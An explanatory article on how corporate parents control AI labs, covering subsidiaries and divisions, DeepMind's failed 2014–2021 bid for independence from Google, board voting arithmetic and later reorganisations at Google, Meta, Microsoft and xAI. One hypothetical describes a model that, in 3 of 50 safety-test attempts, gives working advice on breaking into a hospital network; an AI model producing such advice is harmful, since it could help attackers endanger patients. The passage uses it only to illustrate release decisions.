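# AI research labs and their corporate parents: disputes over control, safety review and publication

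## How authority is divided when a company owns an AI lab

Several of the research groups that build the most capable AI systems belong to much larger companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which also owns Google. FAIR and Meta Superintelligence Labs are parts of Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft has a group called Microsoft AI, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. The researchers in these groups make many decisions themselves about what to study and how to train a model, while the owner pays for the work and sells the results. The two sides usually want much the same thing, but they have disagreed over the group's independence, whether a model was ready for release, which customers should have it, and which papers the researchers could publish.

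A *lab* here is a research group that develops advanced AI models, either as a separate legal company or as a department. The *parent* is the company that owns the lab and can appoint its leaders, set its budget and overrule it. The parent has *legal control*, the power that comes from owning the lab and employing its staff. The lab mostly has *delegated authority*, which is authority to make decisions that the parent grants and can take back.

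### Subsidiaries, divisions and holding-company units

A subsidiary is a separate company with its own directors, accounts and contracts, but another company controls it. Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006, Section 1159* (2006), a company is a subsidiary if another company holds most of its votes, is a shareholder with the right to appoint or remove most of its board, or is a shareholder that controls most of its votes through an agreement with other shareholders.

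A division is not a separate legal entity from its company, so it cannot own a patent or sign a contract in its own name. Its head is an employee like any other.

The third form depends on a holding company, a company whose main business is owning other companies. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that American listed companies must file, describes Alphabet as a collection of businesses, of which Google is the largest. A holding-company unit, such as Alphabet's drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, sits beside the main business rather than under it. Such a unit is usually also a subsidiary; the label describes its place in the group. In principle, the unit's head can go to the holding company without going through the main business's managers, but this makes less difference at Alphabet because Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google.

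A lab's legal form gives it limited protection, because the parent can change it. Three months after SpaceX bought xAI as a company, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company and keep only a SpaceX division (Vedomosti, *Компания xAI станет ИИ-подразделением SpaceX*, 2026). By July the division had been renamed SpaceXAI (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026).

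The directors of a subsidiary owe a legal duty to the subsidiary itself. In Britain, they must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. If the parent is the only shareholder, they must promote the subsidiary's success for the parent's benefit, so the duty is a limited safeguard against the parent's control.

### What the parent keeps

Public filings show how Alphabet legally controls DeepMind's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company has issued one share, which has a face value of a hundredth of a penny and carries the only vote. DeepMind Holdings Limited owns that share, and Alphabet controls DeepMind Holdings. Companies House, the official British company register, lists DeepMind Holdings as having the right to appoint or remove DeepMind's directors, a right that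 Alphabet held directly until November 2019.

DeepMind's board changed when its ownership did. In January 2014, the month Google bought the company, the founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman and the investor Jaan Tallinn resigned as directors. Three new directors joined on the same day, as DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) record. One of them, Kenneth Yi, was still on the board when it approved the 2024 accounts, at which point it had two members, neither of them a founder.

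Employment contracts are a second source of control. The British company DeepMind Technologies has no workforce of its own. Other Alphabet companies employ the people who do its research, and in 2024 they charged it £1.01 billion for staff and related costs. If DeepMind Technologies left the group, the researchers would not automatically go with it.

British law gives an employer the inventions that its staff make in the normal course of their duties, and American technology companies generally reach the same result through employment contracts. A parent can then move the rights between companies in the group as it likes. DeepMind reported in its 2019 accounts that it had transferred its intellectual property to another group company on 31 October of that year, as part of a wider reorganisation. The property had a book value of nil because the company had already written off the research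 as an expense, so that figure does not indicate what the property was worth.

A parent company can also control the computing power that a lab needs to train large models. Alphabet manages its technical infrastructure centrally, according to *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, a note to its accounts. At the end of 2024, DeepMind Technologies' physical assets had a book value of £176,000, all of it in furniture and fittings, and its computer equipment had a book value of zero. All of its £1.3 billion turnover came from other companies in the group, so it had no outside customers to fall back on. Its directors relied on Google LLC's written promise to support it for at least twelve months.

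Delegated authority covers most everyday decisions. In DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, published by Alphabet, the directors explain that operational decisions are "delegated to management on a day-to-day basis". Management reports on research collaborations, business relationships and compliance to Alphabet's board, which sits well above the British company's directors, and those directors receive the same information. This arrangement does not oblige the parent to leave any decision with management. The parent would be obliged to do so only if it accepted a *binding structure*, meaning a board, charter or contract that it cannot change or ignore on its own.

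A lab's staff have some power because they can leave. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI in 2026, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. A parent that overrules its researchers too often may keep the computers and patents but lose the people who knew how to use them. This risk gives a lab influence over its parent, sometimes a great deal, but does not give it the right to decide.

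### Five decisions, and who might make them

Parent companies and labs have fought over five kinds of decisions, and a lab may control one and have no say in another. The most basic is structure, which covers whether the lab is a separate company, who sits on its board, and whether it may ever leave the parent. Reporting lines and resources cover whom the head of the lab answers to and how many people and chips the lab gets. Release is the decision to make a model available to the public or put it into the parent's products. Use concerns what customers may do with the model. For example, a contract with an army might rule out autonomous weapons or permit anything the law allows. Publication covers whether and when researchers may publish a paper.

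In a hypothetical case, a lab has finished a model that did well on all but one of its safety tests. In 3 of 50 attempts, the model gave working advice on breaking into a hospital's network, and the testers cannot tell whether this was luck. The head of the lab wants to wait three weeks and repeat the test.

Suppose a researcher at a company-owned AI lab finds a problem while testing a model. The lab may not get to decide what happens next. The parent company's head of products sets the launch date and thinks the existing evidence is good enough. Repeating the test would take several thousand chips, which the vice president for infrastructure has promised to the advertising business. The head of cloud sales is about to sign a contract with a defence ministry, and he and a company lawyer will decide whether the ministry may use the model to attack networks. The researcher has written a paper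 about the problem, but a research director has to approve it. The chief executive is tired of the argument and is thinking of moving the testers out of the lab.

Each of these people could act within the limits of their job, and the model could still be released with a doubtful result, no second test and no paper, even though nobody had decided that this was the best outcome. In another company, the head of the lab might hold all five powers, but only by delegation, and the chief executive could take back any of them.

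### The arrangements in late 2026

Google has put more of its AI work under one person than its rivals have. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind since Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, and reports to Pichai as a senior vice president (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Pichai's message to staff, published in The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*, puts Kavukcuoglu in charge of frontier research, the Gemini models and the Gemini app, one of the main products built on those models.

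In March 2026, Microsoft separated its work on AI models from its Copilot assistant. Mustafa Suleyman, who had left DeepMind years before and now heads Microsoft AI, kept the models, while Copilot went to other executives. He and those executives all report to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. Ali Farhadi leads a Superintelligence team within Suleyman's area (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). Suleyman was still in his post in late November, when Abhijith M B (2026) reported his warning about AI that improves AI in *Really, really nervous*.

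Meta divides the work of developing its models between two executives. Alexandr Wang leads Meta Superintelligence Labs and was still the company's chief AI officer in October, when Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, described how Wang had won Mark Zuckerberg's trust. In March, The News International's *Meta builds applied AI organisation to improve model performance* reported that a separate engineering group, which supplies the labs with data and internal tools, answers to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. FAIR, Meta's older laboratory for fundamental research, is now part of Superintelligence Labs. Rob Fergus headed FAIR in June, according to an internal post reported in Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*.

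Musk announced in October that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The older name, xAI, remains the clearest. SpaceX has had public shareholders since it listed on the stock exchange in June. RB.RU's *Илон Маск ликвидировал xAI* places the listing shortly before the first name change.

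| Lab | Parent | Legal form | Who leads it, and under whom | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through Google | A unit that spans several group companies, among them a British subsidiary | Koray Kavukcuoglu, under Sundar Pichai; Demis Hassabis is chair | Nolan, August 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Division | Alexandr Wang, under Mark Zuckerberg | Witman, October 2026 |
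| FAIR | Meta | Research group within Superintelligence Labs | Rob Fergus | Axios, June 2026 |
| Microsoft AI | Microsoft | Division | Mustafa Suleyman, under Satya Nadella | Post: Abhijith M B, November 2026. Reporting line: The Indian Express, March 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceXAI, then SpaceXSI) | SpaceX | Division; a separate company until 2026 | Elon Musk, as chief executive of SpaceX | Chu, October 2026 |

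OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the table because no company owns them, though both have large corporate investors. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI could be worth more than $100 billion, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, and Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. But when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received only about 27% of the shares, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's board. Microsoft can enforce its contracts with OpenAI, and the two companies have shared a board for reviewing the safety of models, but Microsoft cannot dismiss OpenAI's directors or move its researchers into Microsoft AI, which competes with OpenAI. Anthropic's big investors, Amazon and Google, also hold minority stakes. An investor may have strong bargaining power,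 especially when it also supplies computing power, but it has to negotiate for things that a parent company could order.

### Weighing the evidence

Most disputes between labs and their parents take place in private, and some sources on them are more reliable than others. Official documents are the most reliable, because directors sign them, auditors check the accounts, and a false statement can bring legal penalties. They are also narrow. On the 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, DeepMind's directors wrote only that it "had no impact on the operations of the company". That may well be true of the legal entity, but it doesn't show what changed for the people. Sworn testimony is nearly as reliable, since a witness who lies risks prosecution and opposing lawyers can press for detail, but it covers only the matters in the lawsuit. People who give first-person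 accounts under their own names risk their reputations, but they have usually chosen what to leave out. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quoted a memo in which Hassabis told staff he had decided the time was right to hand over daily operations, and remarked on its positive spin. The memo is good evidence of his public reasons and weaker evidence of his full ones. A biography written with access, such as Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* on Hassabis and DeepMind, can draw on people who would not otherwise talk, but the biographer may adopt their view of events. The reviewer in *Book review* thought Mallaby's research careful, but could not tell whether one judgement about China was Mallaby's or Hassabis's, and found that other sources disagreed about which bidder had offered DeepMind more autonomy. Anonymous reporting is the least reliable on its own,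 though it often comes first and is sometimes all there is. In March 2026 NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg 'Sidelining' Meta's Highest-Paid Executive* relayed claims that Wang was losing influence; seven months later he still had his title and was appearing on a podcast with Zuckerberg. The story's report of a new engineering group is more credible than its claims about Zuckerberg's intentions, because an internal memo supported it.

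## DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google, 2014 to 2021

Between 2014 and 2021, DeepMind's founders tried several times to put some of the company's decisions beyond Google's reach. They wanted a binding structure, one that Google could not change or ignore on its own. Even a board with strong powers can fall short of this. If a parent signs a contract giving a board the final say over a lab's most powerful models, but keeps the right to dismiss the board's members, it can replace them before a vote it might lose. The board then has only delegated authority. To judge whether a structure is binding, it helps to ask who could stop the parent from breaking it, and whether the parent could remove them first.

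DeepMind made the most extensive documented attempt at independence by a lab that already had a parent company. Most of the evidence comes from journalists citing anonymous sources, and the accounts disagree in places. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, has described the attempt on the record.

### The ethics board promised at the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. On 26 January, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that, according to two people familiar with the deal, Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Efrati put the price at more than $500 million, and later accounts said $600 million or $650 million.

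According to the journalist Parmy Olson (2025) in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of her book *Supremacy*, Demis Hassabis set two conditions for the sale. He required that DeepMind's technology stay out of military use, and he required a signed agreement, drafted by lawyers in London, that an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company built. AGI is a hypothetical AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as a person. The two sides had not settled who would sit on the board, and Hassabis and Suleyman meant to choose the members themselves. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, understood that such a board would make AGI harder to profit from, but he agreed after months of negotiation.

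Five years later, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson identified the contract as the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the deal told him that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable and dangerous technology.

The founders seem to have given up money for this promise. Olson told the podcast Keen On America that DeepMind turned down $800 million from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept a board whose independent members had legal control of AGI. Google paid $650 million. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, gave a similar explanation in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017), though he had not been privy to the negotiations and called the board only part of the reason. Mallaby's biography gives more weight to other motives. Google could credibly promise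 enough computing power, and Hassabis thought that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The $150 million difference therefore overstates what the founders gave up for the board alone.

Even if Hodson's source was right about the wording, the agreement gave the board control only over AGI. AGI did not exist in 2014, so Google could use and sell any less advanced system without the board's approval. Someone would also have had to decide whether a particular system counted as AGI. With billions of dollars depending on that decision, the two sides could easily have disagreed about a system that outperformed people at most tasks but failed at a few.

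Enforcement was a bigger problem. Hodson wrote that Google and DeepMind both signed the contract, but Google owned DeepMind once the sale closed. The founders resigned as directors of DeepMind that same month. If Google had broken the agreement, directors whom Google could replace would have decided whether DeepMind should sue. The founders would have been in a stronger position if they had also signed as individuals, or if the contract had let the ethics board sue on its own, but neither Hodson nor Olson mentions either arrangement.

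### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board met once, in August 2015, at SpaceX's headquarters in California. Olson, relying on a well-informed source, lists ten attendees. Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg came from DeepMind. Google sent Page, its top lawyer Kent Walker, and Sundar Pichai, who became its chief executive that year. The outsiders were Musk, the investor and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

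If all ten had been voting members, neither company would have had a majority. But the outsiders already had connections to DeepMind. Dayan had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral research. Suleyman later told 80,000 Hours that Ord visited DeepMind almost every week for years. Suleyman valued the visits but did not consider them a practical form of oversight. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014 and, in Mallaby's account, was still bitter a year later that the founders had chosen Google. A director is independent if neither the lab nor the parent employs them, but an independent director can still have a strong interest in how the lab does.

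According to Olson, the meeting went smoothly. Soon afterwards Google told the founders that it no longer wanted the board, which angered Suleyman, the board's keenest supporter. Google's reasons included conflicts of interest, since Musk was planning to back AI projects unconnected with DeepMind. In December 2015 Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, a new laboratory with the same goal as DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was furious because he had invited the two men in good faith, and they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then helped to start a rival.

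Google's complaint was fair, since no company would want to describe its most sensitive research to people about to fund a competitor. But the complaint was about particular members, and it would have justified replacing Musk and Hoffman and writing a rule against investing in rivals. Google instead dropped the whole board and no one could stop it, so in practice it could set the Review Agreement aside, whatever its terms.

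In January 2016, five months after the SpaceX meeting, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis about DeepMind's ethics board at a press conference. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied, and added that its purpose for now was to educate its members. The board had convened, but his claim that it was progressing very well is hard to reconcile with Olson's account, unless Google and the founders were still arguing about the board at that point. A year later DeepMind still refused to name any members, although it had published the membership of a separate panel for its health work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence to The Guardian, arguing that a board for long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell when the board stopped meeting, and neither its members nor journalists could publicly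 hold Google to its promise.

Another source, however, told Hodson for his 2019 article that all three founders sat on the ethics board, which suggested that the board still existed. Olson told Keen On America that the board "never actually happened". Both accounts could be nearly right if the contract formally remained in force but the board it provided for did not meet. By then, the founders had moved on to a more ambitious plan.

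### Nine seats and five votes

The ethics board would have controlled one future technology, but the founders next asked for a new structure for the whole company. Mallaby describes these talks in the excerpt from *The Infinity Machine* that Colossus published in March 2026, including one design for a nine-member board with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent directors.

Winning a vote on the nine-member board takes five votes. If the three DeepMind directors and the three Google directors vote as opposing blocs, each side needs two of the three independent directors to win, so the independents decide any dispute between the companies.

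This balance is fragile. If one of the independents always sides with Google, perhaps because he hopes for a job there or owns many of its shares, Google starts with four votes and needs one more, while DeepMind must win over both of the remaining independents. DeepMind's position is worse if one of its own three directors changes sides, because Google gains a vote and DeepMind loses one. The table assumes that each uncommitted director is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. Real directors don't vote at random, but the assumption makes it easy to compare the effect of each lost seat.

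| How the nine directors lean | What DeepMind needs | What Google needs | DeepMind's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 DeepMind, 3 Google, 3 uncommitted | 2 of the 3 uncommitted | 2 of the 3 uncommitted | 50% |
| 3 DeepMind, 4 Google, 2 uncommitted | Both uncommitted | 1 of the 2 uncommitted | 25% |
| 2 DeepMind, 4 Google, 3 uncommitted | All 3 uncommitted | 1 of the 3 uncommitted | 12.5% |
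| 3 DeepMind, 5 Google, 1 uncommitted | Cannot win | Nobody | 0% |

If an independent director has to sit out a vote because of a conflict of interest, as Musk might well have had to, the remaining eight directors can split four to four, so the company needs a rule for ties. Giving the chair a casting vote would make the choice of chair as important as the choice of independents. If a proposal instead fails without five votes, a tie favors the side that is content with the status quo.

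DeepMind and Google would have had six votes together, so the three independents could not have stopped anything they agreed on. Such a board would have protected the lab from its parent, but it would have done much less to protect the public from a release that both wanted, even if all three independents thought the model dangerous. The independently controlled ethics board that Olson describes the founders asking for in 2014 would have been a stricter check on DeepMind itself.

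Control of the board then depends on who appoints the independent directors. If either company appoints two of them and they vote as it wishes, that company has its five votes. If each company appoints one and they choose the third together, the third director may decide every contested question, so the companies will fight over that appointment as hard as they would have fought over the questions. The independent directors could choose their own successors, which would keep both companies out after the first round but leave a small group accountable to no one. A university or learned society could make the appointments, provided it did not depend on Google for research money.

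The power to dissolve the board matters even more, and in Britain it belongs to the company's members. In a company with shares, the members are the shareholders, and under the Companies Act 2006 a simple majority of their votes is normally enough to dismiss a director, whatever the company has promised that director. A parent holding DeepMind's only voting share could therefore have lost a board vote five to four and then removed the five directors who opposed it.

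A charter offers limited protection against this because members can usually amend it with three quarters of the votes. A company's founders may entrench a clause to make it harder to change, but British law still lets the members change it if they all agree. A parent that is the only member can therefore change even an entrenched clause on its own. For a board like this to bind Google, DeepMind needed at least one other member whom Google did not control, with enough votes or protected rights to block a change. DeepMind's founders dealt with this problem in their later plans by getting rid of the shares.

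### From the first term sheet to the second

By 2016 the negotiations had reached a term sheet, a short document listing the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contracts. A term sheet shows that the two sides have found terms they might accept, but most of it is usually not legally binding, so either side can still walk away.

Pichai objected to letting DeepMind go because AI was central to Google's products. DeepMind's founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors to pay for leaving Google. Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting and then backed OpenAI, pledged $1 billion of it.

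The sums were large relative to DeepMind's needs at the time. It lost £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have covered a year and a half, and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. The money would probably have run out sooner, because the annual loss had risen from £282 million in 2017 and training models was becoming more expensive. Outside funding could pay DeepMind's bills after a separation, but Google owned the company and did not have to sell.

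The founders wanted a company limited by guarantee, a legal form that British charities and clubs often use. Such a company has no shares. Its members each promise to pay a fixed sum, often £1, if it closes with debts. No one can gain control by buying shares, but the members still vote, so control depends on who they are. The lack of shares also makes it harder to raise money. An investor cannot buy a stake and wait for the price to rise, so the $5 billion would have had to come as gifts, as loans, or under contracts that promised some other return.

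Suleyman told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the plan was to make DeepMind a "global interest company", with a legal duty to consider everyone affected by its decisions. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for the development of AGI, and the company could have spent much of its income on scientific and social projects. The charter would have freed DeepMind's directors from their duty to run the company for its owner's benefit, and DeepMind would have had no shareholders, the people best placed to object.

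In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders announced the plan, although Google had not approved it. Announcing a plan before it is approved makes it more embarrassing for a parent company to refuse, which may have been the intention. It also commits the lab's leaders, in front of their colleagues, to something they have no power to deliver.

The talks continued, and in 2018 the two sides had another term sheet, this time with $15 billion of funding over ten years. Spread evenly, that is $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019. On paper, it was the closest the founders came to having both independence and the money to use it. But even under a new charter, a lab can remain dependent on its former parent if the parent pays each year and may stop when it dislikes the lab's work, because the lab's directors will think about the next payment before they vote. To bind Google, the agreement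 would have had to specify when Google could withhold the money and who would decide whether it had good cause.

It did not come to that, because the 2018 deal also collapsed.

### Google's case for refusing

Google abandoned the ethics board it had promised DeepMind. But DeepMind's demand for independence went much further than that promise, and Google had good reasons to resist it.

The first reason was money. When the talks ended, according to The Verge's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, Google told the founders that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense given how much it had spent. DeepMind lost £759 million in 2017 and 2019 alone, almost twice the roughly £400 million Google had paid for the company. Google had spent the money to own what DeepMind discovered, and the founders were asking it to give up most of that just as the research was becoming valuable. Google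 therefore had a reason to refuse even if, as an economist might argue, past spending should not affect the decision.

The size of DeepMind's reported losses depended partly on how much other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, paid for its services. According to Hodson, they paid £54 million in 2017. Alphabet controlled both sides of those transactions. If its companies had paid more for the same work, DeepMind would have reported a smaller loss, even though the work was worth no more to them. So although the accounts are good evidence that the group was covering DeepMind's costs, they are a poor measure of what it got in return.

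Some of the return was hard to see. DeepMind said in 2016 that its algorithms for cooling Google's data centres had cut the energy bill by 40%, but insiders told Hodson that such boasts were overblown and that Google had used algorithms for this purpose long before. DeepMind also worked on battery life for Android phones. If these had been the main benefits, Google could have let the lab go and bought the occasional service from it.

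Pichai's strategic argument was stronger, since it concerned what DeepMind might produce next. If AI was going to change search, advertising and every other product, Google would have been handing the research it most needed to a company that could refuse to share it, or could sell it to Microsoft. Later events support his argument. Google DeepMind now builds the Gemini models, on which much of Google's business depends. If the 2018 deal had gone through, Google's best-known AI lab would have been outside its control when ChatGPT arrived four years later. A contract could have reserved some rights for Google, such as early access to new models, but nobody in 2018 knew which rights would matter.

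Hodson describes hundreds of experts who had joined DeepMind because of Hassabis's research programme, many of whom felt closer to him than to Google. If DeepMind had separated, Google would probably have lost most of them at once. It still had Google Brain, which had worked on its products for years, but replacing so many specialists would have been slow and expensive when Facebook and others were trying to hire the same people. The scientists' loyalty also gave the founders leverage, because Google might lose them anyway if it refused too bluntly. This may help to explain why the talks lasted for years, even though Google could have ended them at any time.

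The founders argued that no single corporation should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which reproduces part of the Wall Street Journal article, attributes this reasoning to people familiar with the plans. The argument is serious, and Google's reasons for wanting to keep control do not settle whether it should have it. But it does not follow that control should pass to DeepMind, since anyone worried about one corporation controlling AGI might reasonably also worry about control by three founders and the people they persuade. The founders' side would have held as many seats as Google on the nine-seat board and needed only two more votes for a majority. With no shareholders, the new company would also have faced less outside pressure than Alphabet does from its investors.

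The founders also depended on Page's goodwill. Page admired Hassabis and believed in AGI, and Olson thinks this bond was a large part of why Google left DeepMind alone for years. Pichai was more focused on products, and Mallaby describes tension between him and Hassabis around 2017. Pichai replaced Page as head of Alphabet in December 2019. A binding structure is meant to survive such a change in leadership, and the founders were trying to negotiate one while Page was losing interest in running the company.

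### What DeepMind could not take with it

Leaving would have been complicated even with Google's agreement, because British law has no procedure for converting a company with shares directly into a company limited by guarantee. The founders would have needed to set up a new company and move the business into it piece by piece, with the owner's consent to each transfer.

DeepMind transferred its intellectual property to another group company in October 2019, while the talks were still open. There is no evidence that Google arranged the transfer to block an exit, but it made one harder, because DeepMind would have had to buy back or license the rights to its own past work. A licence would also have had to cover improvements, because new models reuse old code and methods, and DeepMind's former parent could otherwise have claimed a share in later work.

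DeepMind's researchers would have been harder to transfer than its patents. By 2024 they worked for other Alphabet companies, so each would have needed a new contract. They were paid partly in Alphabet shares, and a company limited by guarantee could not offer them shares of its own. The founders also had money at stake, because under the terms of the sale they would receive some of their compensation only if they stayed for a set time. Hodson put the value of Hassabis's stock at around £100 million, and a source close to the company suggested to him that Alphabet had pushed the date back by two years. Hodson doubted that money would decide what Hassabis did. But the delay would have fallen in the last years of the talks, when a credible threat to resign was one of the founders' few means of pressure.

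The new company would also have needed computing power. DeepMind trained its models on Google's machines, and in 2018 few other companies could have supplied as much. Those that could, such as Microsoft and Amazon, competed with Google, which would hardly have agreed to a deal that sent DeepMind to them. The new company would probably have had to sign a long supply contract with Google, which would have given Google another way to put pressure on it.

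Alphabet's directors also owed duties to the company and its shareholders, and an investor could have asked what Alphabet was receiving in return for a lab that had cost it so much. The directors had wide freedom to answer that a friendly, independent DeepMind served Alphabet's interests, and Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin together held a majority of the votes. The directors' duties therefore probably did not forbid a deal, but they made a generous one harder to defend, and Google would have needed a greater benefit in return for giving up more control.

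### The end of the talks

Suleyman blames the failure of DeepMind's bid for independence on the collapse of a separate board, an outside council on AI ethics that Google announced in March 2019. He says the council had taken two years to arrange. It could not block anything, and its members depended on what Google and DeepMind chose to show them. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose past remarks about gay and transgender people caused an outcry. Other members came under pressure to resign, some did, and Google closed the council within about a week of its launch. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Alphabet then "got cold feet" about DeepMind because it expected the same thing to happen to a global interest company.

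His explanation is partly plausible. An executive who had watched the council fall apart would have been reluctant to give real power to independent directors who were famous and controversial. But the collapse of an advisory council is weak evidence about a board with legal authority. The council's members gave up very little by resigning, since they could not have stopped Google from doing anything. A director with a vote on AGI would have had a much better reason to stay. Pichai's main objection also predated the council, so the outcry may have been more an opportunity to refuse than the reason for refusing. Suleyman also had his own part in the affair to defend. He had pushed harder than DeepMind's other founders for outside oversight and had put years into these boards. Later in 2019 he lost his management role at DeepMind after complaints of bullying and moved to a post at Google.

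In April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was formally over. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 21 May, in an article by Olson. The accounts in Slashdot, The Verge and Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) all draw on that article, so they do not independently confirm it. However, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures "within the Alphabet group" over the years. This confirms that there were talks, but makes them sound less radical than a plan for a company without shareholders.

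Hassabis also told the staff that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses from then on. The Wall Street Journal described the board as "staffed mostly by senior Google executives". Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Suleyman already had a seat as a Google executive, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join, according to Fudzilla.

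If such a board had nine members and five were Google executives, those five, voting together, could pass or reject anything, even if Ibrahim and all the other members opposed them. The board would still be useful as a source of advice, because executives sometimes disagree with each other and may change their minds when a colleague raises a good objection.

The council belonged to Google, which could choose its members, change its rules or close it. In a statement to The Verge, DeepMind said it had kept "operational autonomy" and had Alphabet's full support, but Alphabet could withdraw both.

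## Reporting lines, budgets and the absorption of labs into the parent

When DeepMind's bid for independence ended in 2021, the company said it still had operational autonomy, which is a lab's freedom to run its own day-to-day work. A lab has a lot of this freedom if its head answers to someone who rarely interferes, and if it can set its own goals, decide how many people to hire and count on enough computing power without needing approval from managers elsewhere in the parent company.

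A lab can have operational autonomy without legal independence, as DeepMind did in its first years under Google, when Larry Page mostly left it alone. A legally independent lab can also lack operational autonomy. In August 2026 four well-known Google researchers left to found Discovery Loop. Google invested in it and agreed to supply computing power through its cloud business, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. If Discovery Loop came to depend on that supply, it might have to plan its research around what Google was willing to provide, even if it chose its own directors.

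Budgets can change a lab's research without anyone giving it an order. Suppose a parent owns 100,000 AI chips. Its cloud customers have booked 50,000 and its search and advertising businesses need 30,000, which leaves 20,000 for the lab. The lab wants 40,000 to train a new model in 90 days. With half that number, training would take about 180 days, assuming speed is proportional to the number of chips. The head of the lab may well cancel a long-term project to free up more chips for the model. Whoever divided the chips would then have contributed to the cancellation, perhaps without knowing the project existed.

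### Google merges its two labs

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress. In his own memo, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) added that the researchers needed to work faster and simplify how they made decisions.

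The merger gave Hassabis a much larger organisation. As chief executive of Google DeepMind, he took charge of Google's most capable AI systems and of the Brain researchers, who had previously worked separately from his lab. In return, he accepted that Google would use the lab's research in its next products.

Hassabis ran the lab but did not get sole control of its most important project. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Brain, became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai, as Hassabis did. Pichai asked Dean to lead Google's most critical AI projects, starting with a series of models that could handle images and other media as well as text, which became Gemini. If he and Hassabis had disagreed over how many of the lab's researchers should work on Gemini, Pichai would have had to settle it.

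Hassabis also announced a Scientific Board to oversee the lab's research. Koray Kavukcuoglu led it, and he, Hassabis, Dean and two other senior researchers were to choose its other members. The board had little in common with those DeepMind's founders had once asked for, since Hassabis mentioned no outside members and no power to overrule Google.

### Products move into the lab

A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that all the teams building large models in Google Research, the company's other research organisation, would move to Google DeepMind. He wanted to bring the work that used the most computing power together and give Google's product teams a single source of models. Google Research kept areas such as quantum computing and algorithms.

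This made Google DeepMind more powerful inside Google, because no other research group there now had a mandate to build large models. It also made it harder for Google to leave the lab alone, because a product team that cannot get a suitable model elsewhere in the company has good reason to complain to the chief executive when the lab is late.

In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app, Google's rival to ChatGPT, joined the lab as well. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, expected the move to get new models into the app sooner and to make post-training more efficient. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and teach it to follow instructions and behave well. Feedback from an app's users is valuable for this work. The teams for Google's AI Studio and the Gemini programming interface, which serve outside programmers, joined later,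 according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google’s DeepMind for faster progress*.

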